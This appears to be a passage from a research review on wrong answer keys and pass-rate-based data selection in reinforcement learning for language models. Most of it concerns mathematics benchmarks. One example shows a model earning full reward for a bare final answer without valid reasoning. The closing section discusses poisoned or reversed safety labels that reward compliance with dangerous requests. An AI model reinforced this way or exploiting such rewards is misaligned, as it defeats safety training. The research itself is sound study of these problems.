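Earlier studies had reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in the dataset behind one of these claims were correct, because some problems had several valid answers and some answers differed from the correct key only in format. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with only wrong keys. On three sets of benchmarks, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean keys, and about the same as or worse than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the keys wrong, average accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

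The wrong keys in this experiment were the base model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them. Average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the clean ones. Errors of this kind make a hard problem look easier, and a selector that favors low pass rates might miss them. Whether a wrong key raises or lowers a problem's pass rate therefore depends on where the key comes from. A typing error in the key to an easy problem lowers its pass rate, while a key generated by a similar model can raise the pass rate of a problem that neither model can solve.

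Answer keys that the model rarely matches can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random integers from 1 to 1,000, the model became worse than it had been before training. Their groups had 16 answers, so an accidental match would have had an advantage of up to 3.87. That may explain the damage, though they did not isolate the cause.

Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database-query tasks randomly sampled from a widely used training set. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected sample than when trained on the corrected one.

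### Correcting keys during training

Yang and colleagues found that a model can learn to answer problems correctly even when their answer keys are wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose about as fast on these problems as on the others, presumably because skills learned on correctly keyed problems carried over. Accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind only later.

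Their method, online label refinement, uses this early period. After each pass over the data, it records the model's most common answer to each problem and that answer's frequency. It replaces the key with that answer if the answer has also been the most common over the passes so far and its frequency is rising fast enough. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 24.8% before training on 800 problems.

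| Wrong keys | Unreachable keys | With refinement | Reachable keys | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

At a 10% error rate, reachable keys lowered scores by about six points more than unreachable ones. At a 50% error rate, the difference was small on these benchmarks but eight points on three tests of other subjects. The test of reachable keys was harsh because the researchers kept replacing the key with whatever wrong answer the model had just given. A fixed key would match the model's answers less often.

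In the same experiments, the small-loss rule cut accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% when half of the keys were wrong and reachable. A small loss in reinforcement learning often means that all the answers in a group received the same reward, so it is a poor indicator of whether the key is right.

Refinement can also miss false keys. In the example with seven correct answers out of eight, the correct answer starts at 87.5% and has little room to rise. A rule that requires a clear upward trend would probably leave the false key in place, even though the model's answers strongly contradict it. The rule can also replace a correct key with a wrong answer when the model repeats the same mistake across attempts. In the experiments, however, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct.

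Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which correct answers should keep gaining on wrong keys. The share of wrong keys has to stay below

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where *G*_c and *G*_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed problems, and γ measures how much learning one problem helps with another. If *G*_c and *G*_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. A selector with an enrichment factor of 4 would push a dataset with 10% wrong keys past it. The theorem assumes that the model initially finds the correct answer more likely than the false one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also asks whether learning collapses beyond some noise level, and the 90% row of the table, where the model with reachable wrong keys ended below its starting point, suggests that it can.

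Some pipelines choose which questions humans annotate. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) describes a method that estimates the model's uncertainty about each unlabelled question, discards the easy questions, sends the most uncertain ones to human annotators, and trains on the model's own majority answer for the rest. With annotations for 29.3% of the questions, it beat training on the fully annotated dataset. When a majority answer is wrong, though, the method rewards the model for the wrong answer it already gives most often. Annotators may also make more mistakes on the questions they are sent, as in older studies of active learning, but the paper's experiments did not test this.

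### Hard problems with correct keys

Problems with a low pass rate can be poor training data even when their reference answers are correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts mathematics problems by how often a model solves them in eight attempts. Training on medium problems helped most, easy ones gave a smaller but steady gain, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together produced a better model than training on the full dataset.

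A model was then trained on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Some hard problems improved its accuracy on other problems, but some reduced it sharply, sometimes to below that of the untrained model. One of the harmful problems was a geometry problem that needed several steps. The model wrote only the final answer, 40, and earned the full reward because the answer was correct.

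A rare success of this kind gets the same large advantage as a single response that matches a wrong answer key. Checking the keys would not catch it, because the fault is in the reasoning that training reinforces. In other harmful examples, the question did not match the answer, so some keys may also have been wrong. This mixture makes it unsafe to infer an error rate from how badly a hard subset performs.

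### How reliable is a pass rate?

Developers usually estimate pass rates from eight or sixteen attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how reproducible these estimates are, using a small Qwen model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They called a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. To compare two sets of difficult problems, they divided the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1.

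| Attempts per problem | Agreement between two measurements |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

The first two rows are predictions from a statistical model fitted to 128 attempts per problem. To check the statistical model, the researchers recorded its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before running those attempts, and it slightly underestimated the agreement both times. Most of the instability came from chance, since with 32 attempts, measuring the same model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models.

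These errors also affect which wrong keys a filter catches. If the model matches a wrong key 12.5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that it never matches the key in eight attempts. A filter that measures pass rates once before training would then remove the key by luck. A wrong key with a true match rate of 1% has a 92% chance of getting no matches in eight attempts and so looking unreachable. If it stays in the pool, each later group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a match, usually only one, with an advantage of 2.65.

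In general, a problem with true pass rate *p* produces a mixed group with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

The chance that a group of eight responses has mixed rewards is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 66% at 12.5% and 8% at 1%. Hard problems therefore contribute less often, but more strongly when they do. Chakma and colleagues found that, among groups with mixed rewards, the scaling factor from the standard deviation was on average about 17% larger for one set of very hard problems than for easy ones.

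An observed pass rate of zero is weak evidence that a problem is impossible or has a wrong key. Of 218 problems that one published procedure would exclude because at least one training run never rewarded them, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. However, unstable difficulty labels do not necessarily harm training. Two versions of the hard set removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, yet the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. It also had no planted errors, so it cannot show whether unstable labels let more wrong keys through.

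### Safety data

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics or general helpfulness. The nearest test of pass-rate selection on safety data comes from *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for reinforcement learning with less data. In its safety-training tests, keeping 13% to 30.7% of the relevant data preserved the main safety scores and cut training steps by 63% to 75%. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on preference data, reward models trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on a benchmark's safety questions than models trained on all the pairs.

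Both results suggest that selection need not weaken safety training on ordinary data. Neither study planted errors or poison, so neither measured how selection affects bad safety labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned harmlessness data but did not use a selector. The missing experiment would reverse a known share of safety labels, select examples by difficulty, and count how many reversed labels remain after selection.

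Wrong safety labels may do more harm than wrong answer keys in mathematics. A wrong answer key can be any of countless numbers, most of which the model will never produce. A safety label often has only two values, such as "refuse" and "comply", so a model that is not completely consistent will eventually produce the wrong one. If a model refuses a dangerous request seven times out of eight and the label wrongly rewards compliance, the single compliant answer gets an advantage of +2.65. A pass-rate filter would remove this example only if the model refused every time or complied every time.
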